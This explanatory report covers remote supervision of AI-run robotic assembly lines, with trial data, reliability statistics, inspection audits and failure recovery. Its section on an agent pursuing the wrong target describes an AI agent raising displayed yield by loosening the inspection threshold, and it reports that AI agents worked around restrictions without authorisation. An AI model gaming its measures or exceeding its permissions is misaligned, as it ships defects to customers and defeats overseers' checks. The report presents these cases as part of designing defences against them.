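A unit on the example line comes out right first time only if all 20 stations succeed. If each station succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 82% of units (0.99²⁰) come out right first time.

| Success at each station | Units right first time | Units to rework each hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | 13% | 271 |
| 98% | 67% | 103 |
| 99% | 82% | 56 |
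| 99.9% | 98% | 6 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.6 |

A first-pass yield of 99% requires each station to succeed 99.95% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the required rate when failures cluster, because a warped circuit board might cause failures at five stations but count as only one bad unit. It also assumes that every failed operation leads to rework, whereas some failures only waste time.

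### What the factory trials measured

Much of the public evidence on AI-controlled robots in production comes from trials of humanoids, including wheeled ones, in car and electronics plants. The plants were staffed, so the trials provide only indirect evidence about remote supervision.

| Trial | Length | Task success | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, loading sheet metal | Over 1,250 hours | Target: over 99% | Target: none |
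| AgiBot at Longcheer, loading tablets into testers, June 2026 | Over 64 hours | 99.99% | At least one |
| Xiaomi, fitting nuts, March 2026 | 3 hours | 90.2% | Not given |
| Xiaomi, sorting panels, November 2026 | 8 hours | Not given | None |

#### Figure 02 at BMW

The longest of these trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, a humanoid made by the US company Figure, picked up sheet-metal parts and placed three at a time in a welding fixture. It had two seconds to place them within 5 mm of the right position. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours over an 11-month deployment, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Those hours amount to 125 shifts, or about six months of working days, so the 11 months probably include testing.

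Figure set three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds including 37 for loading, correct placement of all three parts in over 99% of cycles, and no interventions during a shift. It didn't publish the placement or intervention rates the robot achieved, and BMW's own account, Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, gives no success rate either. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* correctly describes the numbers as goals, but the *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* from New Market Pitch, a market-research company, lists accuracy above 99% as an achievement.

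A ten-hour shift has room for 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so the robot could fail in four of them and still exceed the 99% success target. To meet the intervention target as well, it would have to correct all four failures without human help.

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, or 700 hours at the target pace, which is only 56% of the reported running time. The robot may have spent the remaining hours waiting for the line, but without a breakdown of those hours, nobody outside the companies can tell waiting from stoppages.

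The forearm failed more often than any other part. Figure blames the difficulty of fitting three directions of movement, electronics and cooling into a small space, and it removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist of the next model. A placement score wouldn't have revealed this weakness, and a short trial might have ended before the first failure. On a line supervised from Penang, someone in Houston would have to replace each broken forearm.

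#### AgiBot at Longcheer

AgiBot's results are closest to the example line in product and pace. Its wheeled G2 robots load tablets into test equipment at a Longcheer factory in Nanchang, China, and sort the good ones from the bad. They handle finished tablets, which is easier than assembling them.

AgiBot has published inconsistent figures. Its April 2026 release gives a success rate of "over 99%" on the company's website but "over 99.9%" in the copy distributed by newswire. The first figure allows ten times as many failures as the second. In April AgiBot also reported more than 140 hours of "cumulative continuous operation", but in July it put the figure at more than 64 hours, even though a cumulative total can't fall. The most likely explanation is that the July figure came from the June livestream, which also ran for just over 64 hours.

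The April release also gives an output of up to 310 units an hour and a cycle of about 19 to 20 seconds. One robot handling one tablet every 19 seconds can process only 189 an hour. Two robots could process between 360 and 379, which leaves some time for waiting. AgiBot mentions several robots on the line, so the two figures are compatible if 310 is the output of the whole line. They'd also be compatible if a robot handled two tablets in each cycle.

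In June, AgiBot broadcast six days of production. It reports 64,828 tasks, 99.99% of them successful, and a line output of 17,625 tablets. That works out at about 275 tablets an hour and 3.7 tasks per tablet. Allowing for rounding, a 99.99% success rate means between four and nine failed tasks. If each failure affected a different tablet, between 99.95% and 99.98% of tablets would have been handled without one.

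*China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) describes one of the failures, in which a robot lost communication with a tester and two tablets ended up stacked together, so somebody had to step in. The success rate dipped to about 99.96%. The robot reported the fault, moved to another test station and resumed work about two minutes later. A remote supervisor could have seen the fault and redirected the robot, but somebody on site would still have had to separate the tablets unless a suitable arm was within reach.

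The "continuous" operation also ran only from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., matching the factory's schedule, so the trial is weaker evidence about unattended nights. By the time the trial began, the robots had worked on a secondary line since December and on the main line since March, and engineers had fixed about 60 problems, including collisions caused by misread sensors and commands that never arrived.

#### Xiaomi's car factory

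Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, gives its robots a harder job. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) describes them fitting self-tapping nuts on both sides of a part at once, in a 76-second cycle. Three hours of continuous work is about 142 cycles, so a 90.2% success rate probably means about 14 failures, or one every 13 minutes. With so few cycles, the long-run success rate could be anywhere from 84% to 94%.

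By July the success rate had risen to 98%, one percentage point below the rate for human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Two new tasks, sorting console panels and folding parts boxes, had success rates of 90%. Xiaomi gave no cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy or number of parts for the improved result, according to humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*. Without a cycle time, readers cannot tell whether the robot became more accurate by slowing down.

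If people also succeed only 99% of the time at each station, a line with 20 manual stations would get just 82% of its units right first time. In practice, workers often notice their own mistakes, or the previous person's, and fix them before anybody counts them. A manufacturer that replaces the workers also loses those corrections.

In November, Xiaomi reported the robot's first eight-hour shift in a car factory (Gasgoo, *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress*, 2026). *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) adds that the robots sorted console panels and, according to Xiaomi, corrected problems without human intervention. Xiaomi did not give the number of panels or the success rate. If the rate was still 90%, as in July, the robots misplaced one panel in ten during a shift with no human intervention.

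#### Speed

A robot can be reliable and still too slow. The chief brand officer of UBTech, another Chinese maker, said its Walker S2 humanoid is 30% to 50% as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes (Ngo, 2026, *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*). The company aims for 80% by 2027. BMW's logistics chief at Spartanburg likewise said the Figure robots now sorting parts there are "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, 2026, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*).

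An analyst quoted by Ngo argues that 80% may be enough because robots don't take breaks or holidays. That is plausible for stacking boxes, where a robot can catch up overnight, but on an assembly line the slowest station sets the pace for the whole line. One robot working at half speed would cut the example line from 310 units an hour to 155, unless the manufacturer added a second robot at that station.

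#### The people standing by

Success rates from staffed factories may partly reflect help that nobody recorded. Figure defined an intervention as a person pausing or resetting the robot, so somebody had to be available. AgiBot's robots shared their line with human operators. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) describes Xiaomi's March trial as a supervised internship.

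New Market Pitch's tracker, which runs to April 2026, concludes that every humanoid then working in a factory still needed an on-site supervisor. Its main example is Digit, which carries baskets of bearing parts inside a plexiglass enclosure at a Schaeffler plant in South Carolina while a contractor from the robot's maker watches. The tracker also lists a trial at the car-parts maker Magna in which people mostly teleoperated the robot. New Market Pitch sells market research and did its own grading, so the general conclusion still needs checking. But the examples are a good reason to ask who was nearby, and what they did, before applying a success rate to an unattended line.

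### What a run without errors proves

In April 2026 AgiBot also reported that its robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours with no errors (CnTechPost, *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation*, 2026). This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, because a robot that fails occasionally will sometimes complete a run without errors.

Suppose the robot fails with probability *p* on each task, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of a clean run of *n* tasks is then:

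*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If the robot failed in 0.05% of tasks, it would still complete all 2,283 without error 32% of the time, so the run can't rule out that rate. At 0.2%, a clean run would happen only 1% of the time. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The formula gives 5% when *p* is 0.13%, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as 0.13%. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of tasks.

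At a failure rate of 0.13%, the example line would have about eight failures an hour. A day without failures from one robot therefore doesn't quite prove a success rate of 99.9%, and higher rates take much longer to prove.

| Success rate to prove | Operations needed without a failure | Time at one station |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 300 | 1 hour |
| 99.9% | About 3,000 | 10 hours |
| 99.99% | About 30,000 | 4 days |
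| 99.999% | About 300,000 | 40 days |

A long run with a few failures can be better evidence of reliability than a short run with none. If the June livestream had six failures in 64,828 tasks, the same method gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.02%, roughly a seventh of the limit from the run with no failures.

These limits depend on failures being independent. In a factory they often aren't, because a worn gripper pad or a bad batch of connectors can cause dozens of failures in a row. If all 2,283 tests used one batch, they don't show how reliably the robot handles others. The test period should therefore include several batches, product changes, shift changes and at least one replacement of the parts that wear.

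A clean run is even weaker evidence if it is chosen afterwards. AgiBot reported over 140 hours of operation in the same month, enough for 17 eight-hour runs. A robot with a failure rate of 0.13% would have a 5% chance of completing any given run without a failure, but a 58% chance of at least one clean run among the 17. The manufacturer of the example line should fix the start, length and pass mark before the test begins.

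It also needs to define a task. AgiBot's clean run averaged one task every 12.6 seconds, but a full cycle takes one robot 18 to 20 seconds, so either several robots took part or a task is only part of a cycle. If tasks were counted as they were in June, the 2,283 tasks would cover only about 620 tablets, and the run would be weaker evidence of reliability per tablet.

### When the inspection gets worse and the figures improve

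The calculations so far assume that someone knows which operations failed. On the example line, an AI inspection system supplies much of that information, and it also makes mistakes.

Suppose the line makes 10,000 units in about 32 hours, and 100 of them are bad. The AI catches 95% of the bad units and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. Its catch rate then drifts down to 70%, while everything else stays the same.

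| | Catch rate 95% | Catch rate 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad units rejected | 95 | 70 |
| Good units rejected | 198 | 198 |
| All rejects | 293 | 268 |
| Escapes | 5 | 30 |
| Yield on the supervisor's screen | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| True first-pass yield | 99% | 99% |

Six times as many bad units now reach customers, but the supervisor in Penang sees fewer rejects and a slightly better yield. Few people investigate an apparent improvement, and a control chart probably won't reveal the problem either. The number of rejects per batch of 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 17 through chance alone, so a fall of 25 is well within the usual limit of three standard deviations.

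Checking the rejected units by hand doesn't show whether the inspection has got worse or the line has improved, either. Someone who did so would find 70 real defects among them instead of 95, but they would find the same number if the inspection worked as well as before and the line made 74 bad units instead of 100. The two cases differ only in the units that passed, so somebody has to examine some of those.

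#### Blind audits

In a blind audit, an inspector examines a random sample of units without knowing which ones the AI passed. The sample should include some units the AI rejected, because an inspector who knows that every unit has passed may look less carefully.

Few of the units that pass are defective, so the sample has to be large. In 3,000 passed units, an audit would find on average between one and two escapes before the drift and nine after it. If the manufacturer sets the alarm at five escapes, it will go off 2% of the time for a healthy system and 95% of the time for the drifted one. This assumes the audit finds every defect, which is optimistic when people are looking for rare faults.

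Spread over a week, 3,000 audits come to about 18 an hour. At three minutes each, they occupy one person almost continuously, and that person has to be in Houston, or wherever the units go for testing. A supervisor in Penang can review the inspection photographs and catch cases where the AI misjudged a clear picture, but can't find a bent pin that the photographs don't show. A proper audit needs a different view, an electrical test or sometimes partial disassembly.

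#### Seeded defects

Seeding requires far fewer units, since 30 known defects are about as informative as 3,000 random units. Someone in Houston puts units with known defects on the line, and the software counts how many the AI catches. With 30 seeded units, a system that catches 95% of defects will miss five or more only 1.6% of the time, while one that has drifted to 70% will miss that many 97% of the time.

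Seeding tests only defects that somebody thought of. A connector made crooked by hand may also be easier to spot than one made crooked by a worn gripper pad, which would make the inspection look better than it is. Real defects that inspection missed, found through audits and customer returns, make better seeds. The manufacturer needs both frequent seeding to detect a fall in performance on known defects and slower audits to discover unknown ones.

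Each seeded unit needs a reserved serial number that the shipping system will reject, and someone has to account for every seeded unit at the end of the shift. Otherwise the test itself could let a defective unit leave the factory.

### Pegatron's 67%

The 67% fall in defect rates that NVIDIA links to Pegatron's assembly-monitoring agent could also reflect fewer detected defects rather than fewer defects. A real improvement is quite believable, because a worker who hears about a missing screw immediately can fit it before closing the case, and high staff turnover at Pegatron meant that many workers were probably still learning. Worse inspection is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If the real defect rate had stayed constant, the share of defects caught would have had to drop from, say, 95% to 31%.

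It's much harder to say how large the improvement was, because NVIDIA gives no starting defect rate, period or number of lines. A fall from 3% to 1% would mean 200 fewer defective units in every 10,000, while a fall from 0.03% to 0.01% would mean two fewer. The figure also depends on when Pegatron counts defects. If it counts them at final inspection, the total leaves out every error that a worker corrects on the spot, even though the correction took time and the unit wasn't right first time.

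NVIDIA sells the software and also reports a 67% reduction in the time Pegatron needs to deploy an inspection model, which is an unrelated saving. The matching numbers may be a coincidence. Even if the figure is accurate, it applies to people working with an AI checker, and a factory without those people would lack the workers who fit the missing screw.

### Moving supervision off site in stages

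Some trials moved towards production in steps. Humanoid built a physical copy of the Erlangen workplace and tested its robot there before the robot spent two weeks in the factory. AgiBot's robots spent about three months on Longcheer's secondary line before joining the main one. According to New Market Pitch, Toyota's Canadian plant tried three Digit robots for a year before agreeing to take seven.

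Those steps tested the robot. Moving the supervisor away needs a test of its own, which could have four stages on the example line:

1. **Deliberate faults.** Before normal production starts, staff in Houston load crooked connectors, remove parts and cut the link to Penang. They check that each station reaches a safe state and that the right request arrives. Every one of these tests has to succeed, because they cover faults that the manufacturer already knows about.
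2. **Penang watches.** Supervisors in Houston run the line. Penang receives the same requests and records what it would do before seeing what Houston did. Disagreements often reveal a missing camera angle or a sound that only Houston could hear.
3. **Penang decides.** Staff in Houston stay beside the line but act only when Penang asks or when safety requires it.
4. **Nobody stands by.** Houston's staff leave the line for one shift, then for more, with someone in the building on call. The first such shifts should be in the daytime, when help is closest.

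The third stage is the most revealing, provided that staff record all the help they give. A technician who straightens a connector while walking past has intervened, because that connector would have jammed in an empty building. The safety circuit records each time a guard door opens, so the manufacturer can compare those records with the list of interventions. If there are 40 openings and 25 recorded interventions, somebody needs to explain the other 15 openings.

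Before this stage begins, the manufacturer writes down what the line must achieve. These limits, for one week of production around the clock, are examples:

| Measure | What the manufacturer checks in a week | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 52,080 operations at each station | Fewer than 40 failures per station |
| Intervention rate | Every intervention, remote or on site | Five an hour |
| Uptime | 168 scheduled hours | At least 95% |
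| First-pass yield | 52,080 units, with audits to check the count | At least 98% |
| Catch rate | 30 seeded units for each main type of defect | No more than four missed |
| Escapes | 3,000 audited units that passed inspection | No more than four |

Fewer than 40 failures would show, with 95% confidence, that a station succeeds more than 99.9% of the time under the conditions of that week. The line has to meet all six limits, so a high yield can't make up for a poor catch rate. It should also record how many interventions the Penang team completed without physical help from anyone in Houston, because that number determines whether the fourth stage is possible.

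A week may go well only because nothing rare happened, so the manufacturer should repeat the deliberate faults during the fourth stage. For example, someone can cut the link at 3 a.m. Houston time or stage a jam ten minutes before the shift change in Penang. The supervisors shouldn't know the time of a test, because people behave differently when they expect one, but the person on call in Houston should know it.

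Seeding and audits continue after the last stage, since the catch rate can fall at any time. The manufacturer also has to decide in advance which results or changes will send the line back a stage. If five out of 30 seeded defects are missed, a person should return to checking the product by hand that same day. When a new product or robot model is introduced, the stations it affects should return to the third stage, because the evidence from the previous week's operations is about the old product or model.

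## Recognising failures and recovering from them

A line that has passed its tests will still fail sometimes, and the supervisor in Penang has to work out what has gone wrong from a few signals on a screen. The table sorts failures on the example line by which signal appears first.

| First sign in Penang | Likely failure | First action |
|---|---|---|
| One station stops and asks for help | Jam, dropped part or safety stop | Find the cause before retrying |
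| Nothing stops, but a chart creeps or a later station rejects more units | Drift | Hold the station's output and send someone to look |
| The same fault appears at several stations or plants within hours | Bad shared update | Halt the update everywhere |
| One figure improves suddenly after an AI agent changes a setting | Agent pursuing the wrong target | Block the agent's changes and restore the setting |
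| The video and the production counters disagree | Frozen feed or outdated digital twin | Send no movement commands |
| All 20 stations go silent at once | Lost network or cloud service | Phone Houston |
| Someone logs in or changes a setting without explanation | Intrusion | Cut remote access |

Jams, drift, bad updates and misdirected agents also occur in AI-run factories with people on the floor, but distance makes these problems harder to notice and slower to fix. Remote supervision also depends on video feeds, long-distance links and remote logins, all of which can fail or be misused.

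### A station stops

Stoppages are the easiest failures to notice but not always easy to diagnose. A robot can pick up a part that has slipped from its gripper, but moving again may be dangerous if an obstacle has triggered a safety stop. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes a planning system for a real robot arm that has to tell such cases apart, then re-grasp the part or clear the obstacle instead of just repeating the failed action. On the example line, the supervisor in Penang can approve a new grasp, but after a safety stop someone in Houston has to check that the obstacle isn't a person.

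A station may stop because another one failed. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) adapted the robot foundation model π0.5 to a packing job at Siemens's Erlangen factory. The robot had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a product's box. The team collected 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours' worth, and added lights and fixtures to keep conditions constant.

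The results still fell short of expectations. In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product, where they would stop the box from closing flat. In 23%, the robot picked up several bags at once. The paper gives no overall success rate, but the percentages for the last trial are only possible if at least 13 attempts failed, so the robot packed at most 17 of the 30 bags correctly. On a production line, the box-closing machine would probably jam and trigger the alarm. A supervisor who checked only that machine would clear the jam without correcting the packing fault that caused it, and the machine would soon jam again.

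Many of the failures happened because the cameras had a poor view, so the lasting fix may be another camera angle rather than more training. Some repeated stoppages need a stronger part, as Figure's forearm failures did.

A badly worded instruction can cause a second failure during recovery. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot foundation models on simulated tabletop tasks rather than industrial ones. All six succeeded at least 96% of the time, but when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, success rates fell to between 51% and 82%. Supervisors should therefore choose recovery commands from a tested list instead of typing their own.

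### A station drifts

Drift starts with a small physical change. A cleaner knocks a camera, a lamp dims, a supplier changes the colour of a connector or a gripper pad wears down. The station keeps running, but it fails more often or its output gets worse.

Robot foundation models are sensitive to such changes because they learn to associate particular images with particular movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that modest changes to the camera or the robot's starting position could cut success in simulation from 95% to below 30%. Models have improved since then. When the camera view changed, π0 succeeded in 15.8% of those tests, while Wang and colleagues measured 70.6% for its successor, π0.5.

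Two studies with real robots found larger drops than the latest simulations did. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) reports 1,500 trials on two-armed robots, some of them with a model called Fast-WAM. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) compares several learned methods for fitting gears together, with 20 trials per condition. For each change, the table gives the gear results for the method it affected most.

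| What changed | Setting | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view, average of six models | Simulation | 97% | 58% |
| Robot set-up, average of six models | Simulation | 97% | 60% |
| Lighting, average of six models | Simulation | 97% | 95% |
| Low light, Fast-WAM | Real robots | 81% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar tabletop, Fast-WAM | Real robots | 81% | About 1% |
| Camera moved 2 cm, gear assembly | Real robot | 90% | 10% |
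| Force sensor wrong by 2 N, gear assembly | Real robot | 90% | 35% |

The lighting results are the most worrying. Fast-WAM was also one of the six models tested in simulation, where it succeeded 94% of the time under changed lighting. The real trials used different tasks and perhaps dimmer light, but a manufacturer shouldn't rely on simulation to show that a robot can cope with a failing lamp.

Better training can prevent much of the damage. A version of Fast-WAM that learned from partly hidden images succeeded 73% of the time in low light and 65% to 78% on the unfamiliar tabletops. One of the gear-assembly methods kept a 90% success rate after the camera moved. *M-WAM* (2026) reports that, in simulation, a new model lost only 6.6 percentage points when the cameras were 5 cm higher, while others lost 39 to 57. However, the researchers recalibrated the cameras after moving them, which would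 not happen if a camera were knocked without anyone noticing.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to simulating ordinary wear. It changed only the robot's hardware and set-up, at five levels of severity. The average success rate was 93.2% on an unchanged robot, 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the worst. Worn or oversized gripper pads reduced the average to about 84% across the five levels. Training on varied images helped with moved cameras but not with a calibration error between camera and arm, because that error doesn't change the images.

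The force-sensor result is relevant to station 9, where a 2 N sensor error would shift the control chart exactly as far as the worn pad did. The supervisor would see that something was wrong but not whether the pad or the sensor had caused it. Someone in Houston would have to press a reference weight against the sensor to find out.

A fixed mark in each camera's view lets software detect when the camera has shifted, before the robot starts to fail. The wrist camera needs particular attention because the models in *RoboLab* (2026) coped with large lighting changes in simulation but usually needed that camera close to its original position. Moving a camera back is quicker than retraining a model. Pads should be replaced after a set number of insertions, and any change of parts, lamps or cameras should trigger a short repeat of the station's acceptance test.

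Even a small drift can make precise assembly fail. In *RoboBuilder* (Bhat, Uy and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, controlled a simulated arm and placed 48.2% of parts within 10 mm of the target but only 1.8% within 1 mm. When it could write its own image-analysis code, it placed 5.7% within 1 mm. A model trained for one station should do much better, but a camera error that hardly affects box stacking can still make a connector miss its socket.

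Few published models address these problems in full. In their March 2026 survey of 324 models, Kube and colleagues credited the best model with only about 12% of their criteria for industrial use. Just 14 models met the criterion for robustness to changes in the environment, and 3.4% met any criterion for safety and compliance. These scores may be too low, because the automated grader was cautious. In a check of three papers, it missed about 23% of the criteria that experts considered met. The survey also graded papers, and a commercial system may add safeguards that the underlying paper doesn't mention.

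### A bad update reaches several plants

A manufacturer that uses one model in several plants can improve or disrupt all of them with a single update. Testing the update at one plant doesn't rule out failures at the others, because the plants' cameras, parts and calibration differ.

The results from Cui and colleagues show how this could happen. Averaged over the five severity levels, π0.5 succeeded 75% of the time with calibration errors and 74% with a moved camera. For X-VLA, a competing model, the rates were 97% and 30%. Replacing π0.5 with X-VLA would therefore help a plant with poor calibration but cause many more failures at one with a displaced camera.

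Withdrawing a bad update doesn't necessarily repair the machines that received it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. A plant with two people on the night shift would struggle to repair 20 stations that way.

The lasting fix is to install updates in stages. Suppose a new model lowers task success from 99.9% to 99%. In three hours at a single station, the manufacturer can expect about nine failures instead of one. An alarm set at five failures would catch the bad update about 95% of the time and stop a good one less than 1% of the time. If the manufacturer installed the same update on ten lines at once, their 200 stations would produce 620 failures an hour.

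After the first station, the update can go to one line and then one plant, with each stage lasting through at least one change of parts and one change of shift. Each plant should keep the old version on a local computer so that it can go back without relying on the network. A staged rollout only catches faults that somebody measures, so the first station's units also need a more thorough inspection than usual.

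### An agent pursues the wrong target

An AI agent can follow its instructions literally and still damage production. Suppose the manufacturer tells an agent to raise the yield shown on the supervisor's screen and lets it adjust the inspection threshold. The easiest way to raise that figure is to loosen the threshold so that more units pass.

In the earlier example of 10,000 units, the screen showed a yield of 97.1% and five of the 100 bad units escaped. If the agent loosens the threshold so that inspection catches only 60 bad units and rejects only 50 good ones, the displayed yield rises to 98.9%, but escapes rise to 40.

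An agent can also exceed its instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in October 2026 that their agents had sometimes worked around restrictions or done things nobody had authorised, though these cases involved software, not factories.

An agent's change, unlike drift, happens at an exact time, so the supervisor can check the log to see whether a rise in yield followed one. If yield jumped two minutes after the agent changed an inspection threshold, the supervisor restores the old threshold and holds every unit that has passed inspection since the change. The supervisor then seeds defects to test whether the inspection is working again.

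To prevent a repeat, the manufacturer should stop agents from changing the measurements used to judge them. An agent that schedules work shouldn't be able to alter inspection thresholds, alarm limits or logs. Software outside the agent has to enforce this, because the agent may misread a written instruction. The manufacturer can also pair each target with a measure that would get worse if the agent cheated. For example, it can track yield alongside the share of deliberately planted defects that inspection catches.

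### The picture no longer matches the floor

Video can freeze, lag or come from the wrong camera. A digital twin can become outdated when someone moves a fixture in Houston without updating the model. In both cases the supervisor makes sensible decisions based on inaccurate information about the factory.

A stale picture is hard to spot when each station makes the same movements 310 times an hour, because a replayed clip looks like normal production. The best clue is a mismatch between the video and other data. If the counter at station 9 has risen by five but the video still shows the same connector in the gripper, one of them is wrong. Until someone in Houston has looked, the supervisor should treat the station as invisible and send no movement commands. A frozen picture of an empty cell is particularly dangerous because someone may have walked in since, which is one reason the local safety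 circuit shouldn't rely on video.

The robot's own cameras can have the same fault. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) delayed, froze or replayed one of a simulated robot's two camera feeds, and the success rates of six models fell from between 92.5% and 98.8% to between 16.6% and 34.5%. In 200 runs on a real arm, the effect of stale images varied with the task and the model.

In the same tests, the models still succeeded 81% to 93% of the time when the researchers hid the target object from the cameras, probably because they had memorised where it usually was. A station with a blocked camera could therefore run well until a part arrives out of place, so a good success rate doesn't mean the cameras are working.

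A small clock in view of each camera lets people and software check whether the picture is current, and the display should go blank when an image is more than a couple of seconds old. Digital twins need to be checked against the physical station. After any change to a station, someone in Houston can move a test piece to a known position and ask someone in Penang whether the twin shows it there. Singh reports that large-scale use of digital twins for maintenance is still rare, so few factories have much practice at this.

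### The network or a cloud service fails

When all 20 stations disappear from the screen at once, the link has probably failed, because 20 stations rarely break in the same second. The line follows its stored plan for an outage, and the supervisor phones Houston over a separate connection to find out what the line is doing.

Cable damage slows a connection more often than it ends it. On 6 September 2025, cuts to undersea cables in the Red Sea began to affect traffic between Asia and Europe. Techzine (2025) reported disruption in countries including India, Pakistan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft rerouted traffic for its Azure cloud service, so the service continued with longer delays, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025). Fortune (2025) explained that internet providers usually have several routes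 and can switch between them. These reports describe slow connections but don't describe any factories stopping.

The example line would probably have avoided disruption, because traffic between Malaysia and Texas normally crosses the Pacific. But if its backup route ran through the Red Sea, it could have lost the backup without anyone noticing. A detour that added 200 milliseconds would make no practical difference to a supervisor approving a held unit, but it would slow teleoperation further.

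If the inspection AI runs in a distant cloud data centre that fails, staff in Penang may still have perfect video of the line, but the AI can't inspect the products. Uninspected products would fill a ten-space holding lane in under two minutes.

Any model that the line needs in every cycle should therefore run in the plant. Supervisors also need two network links that follow different physical routes. Buying from two providers doesn't guarantee this, because both may lease capacity on the same cable. The manufacturer should ask for the routes in writing and regularly disconnect the main link to check that the backup works.

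### Someone breaks in

An attacker who steals a supervisor's login can see and control everything the supervisor can. Attackers can also get in through the connections that equipment suppliers use for maintenance. The first sign of an intrusion may be a login at an odd hour, a changed setting or a command that nobody in Penang remembers sending.

Houston should then disconnect all remote access, including the suppliers', and keep the logs as evidence. The line should stop unless people on site can compare its settings with a copy that the attacker couldn't reach. Units made since the first suspicious login go on hold, because the attacker may have changed a torque setting or an inspection threshold.

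The 2025 cyber attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how long recovery can take. It stopped production for five weeks from 1 September and affected about 5,000 businesses, and full recovery was not expected before January 2026, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). Hallam's *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (2025) reports that the company's British plants normally build about 1,000 cars a day.

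The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the attack's cost to the economy at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. ITPro gives the Centre's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom. Computer Weekly links the attack to a loose hacking collective called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters.

These reports don't link the attack to remote supervision of production, and Jaguar Land Rover's factories have workers on site. But a remotely supervised plant could face the same kind of shutdown, with fewer people there to check and restart the equipment. The Cyber Monitoring Centre warned that the cost could exceed the £1.9 billion estimate if the attack turned out to have significantly affected factory control systems, so the estimate doesn't depend on serious damage to the machines.

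### The CISA guidance

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, and eight partner agencies from seven countries in all published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary and addresses critical infrastructure such as power and water, but most of it applies to factories too. It has four principles:

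- Understand AI's particular risks, and train staff to work without it.
- Use AI only where it suits the task better than simpler technology, and control what suppliers can do with the plant's data.
- Assign responsibilities, and test AI away from production before installing it.
- Monitor the AI, keep people involved in important decisions and plan for its failure.

The agencies are firmest about safety, writing that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without human involvement, which is hard to reconcile with a robot model that chooses movements several times a second. On the example line, the practical equivalent is for people to approve the model, its limits and any unusual action, while conventional controllers enforce those limits in every cycle.

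The advice on networks also needs adapting. CISA prefers systems in which the plant sends data out and nobody outside has a permanent way in. That suits monitoring, but a supervisor in Penang also has to send commands. The manufacturer can send video and measurements out through one channel and accept a short list of permitted commands through another. The command channel should open only for a named supervisor's shift, close automatically afterwards, and pass through a closely monitored computer in Houston.

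Two recommendations deal with recovery. The plant should record a known good state, meaning a set of software and settings that it can restore from backup. It should also decide in advance how bad the AI's results must be before it returns to conventional automation or manual work. A factory with almost no staff can't switch to manual work, so the example line needs a conventional program for its most important stations, even if that program is slower and needs parts placed in exact positions.

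The agencies also want logs to show whether an AI or a person took each action, which would make the agent in the yield example much easier to catch. But they leave the thresholds to each operator and don't discuss supervision from another continent.

### Recovering from a bad update

Suppose a new model is installed at station 9 of the example line at 1 a.m. Houston time. The model passed its tests elsewhere, but here it tilts the connectors slightly as it inserts them.

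**Detection.** If the tilt raises the force on every connector, the control chart crosses its limit within a few minutes. The supervisor sees that the model changed at 1 a.m. and identifies the change as the likely cause by 1:10. If the new model instead bends a pin on one unit in 50 without changing the average force, the chart stays normal, and nobody notices until an inspector in Houston tests some units electrically at 9 a.m.

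**Containment.** The supervisor pauses station 9 with its arm in a clear position and blocks shipment of every unit that has passed through since 1 a.m. The remote operations centre stops the same update at other plants. They do this before anyone knows the exact cause, because a needless pause does much less harm than shipping bad units.

To return to the old version, Houston's local computer reloads the previous model along with its calibration and settings, because nobody has tested the old model with the new settings. The supervisor then checks which version the robot is running, because the new one may still be in its memory.

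**Tracing and quarantine.** The production-tracking system lists every unit that station 9 handled with the new version. The number of units depends almost entirely on how long it took to detect the failure.

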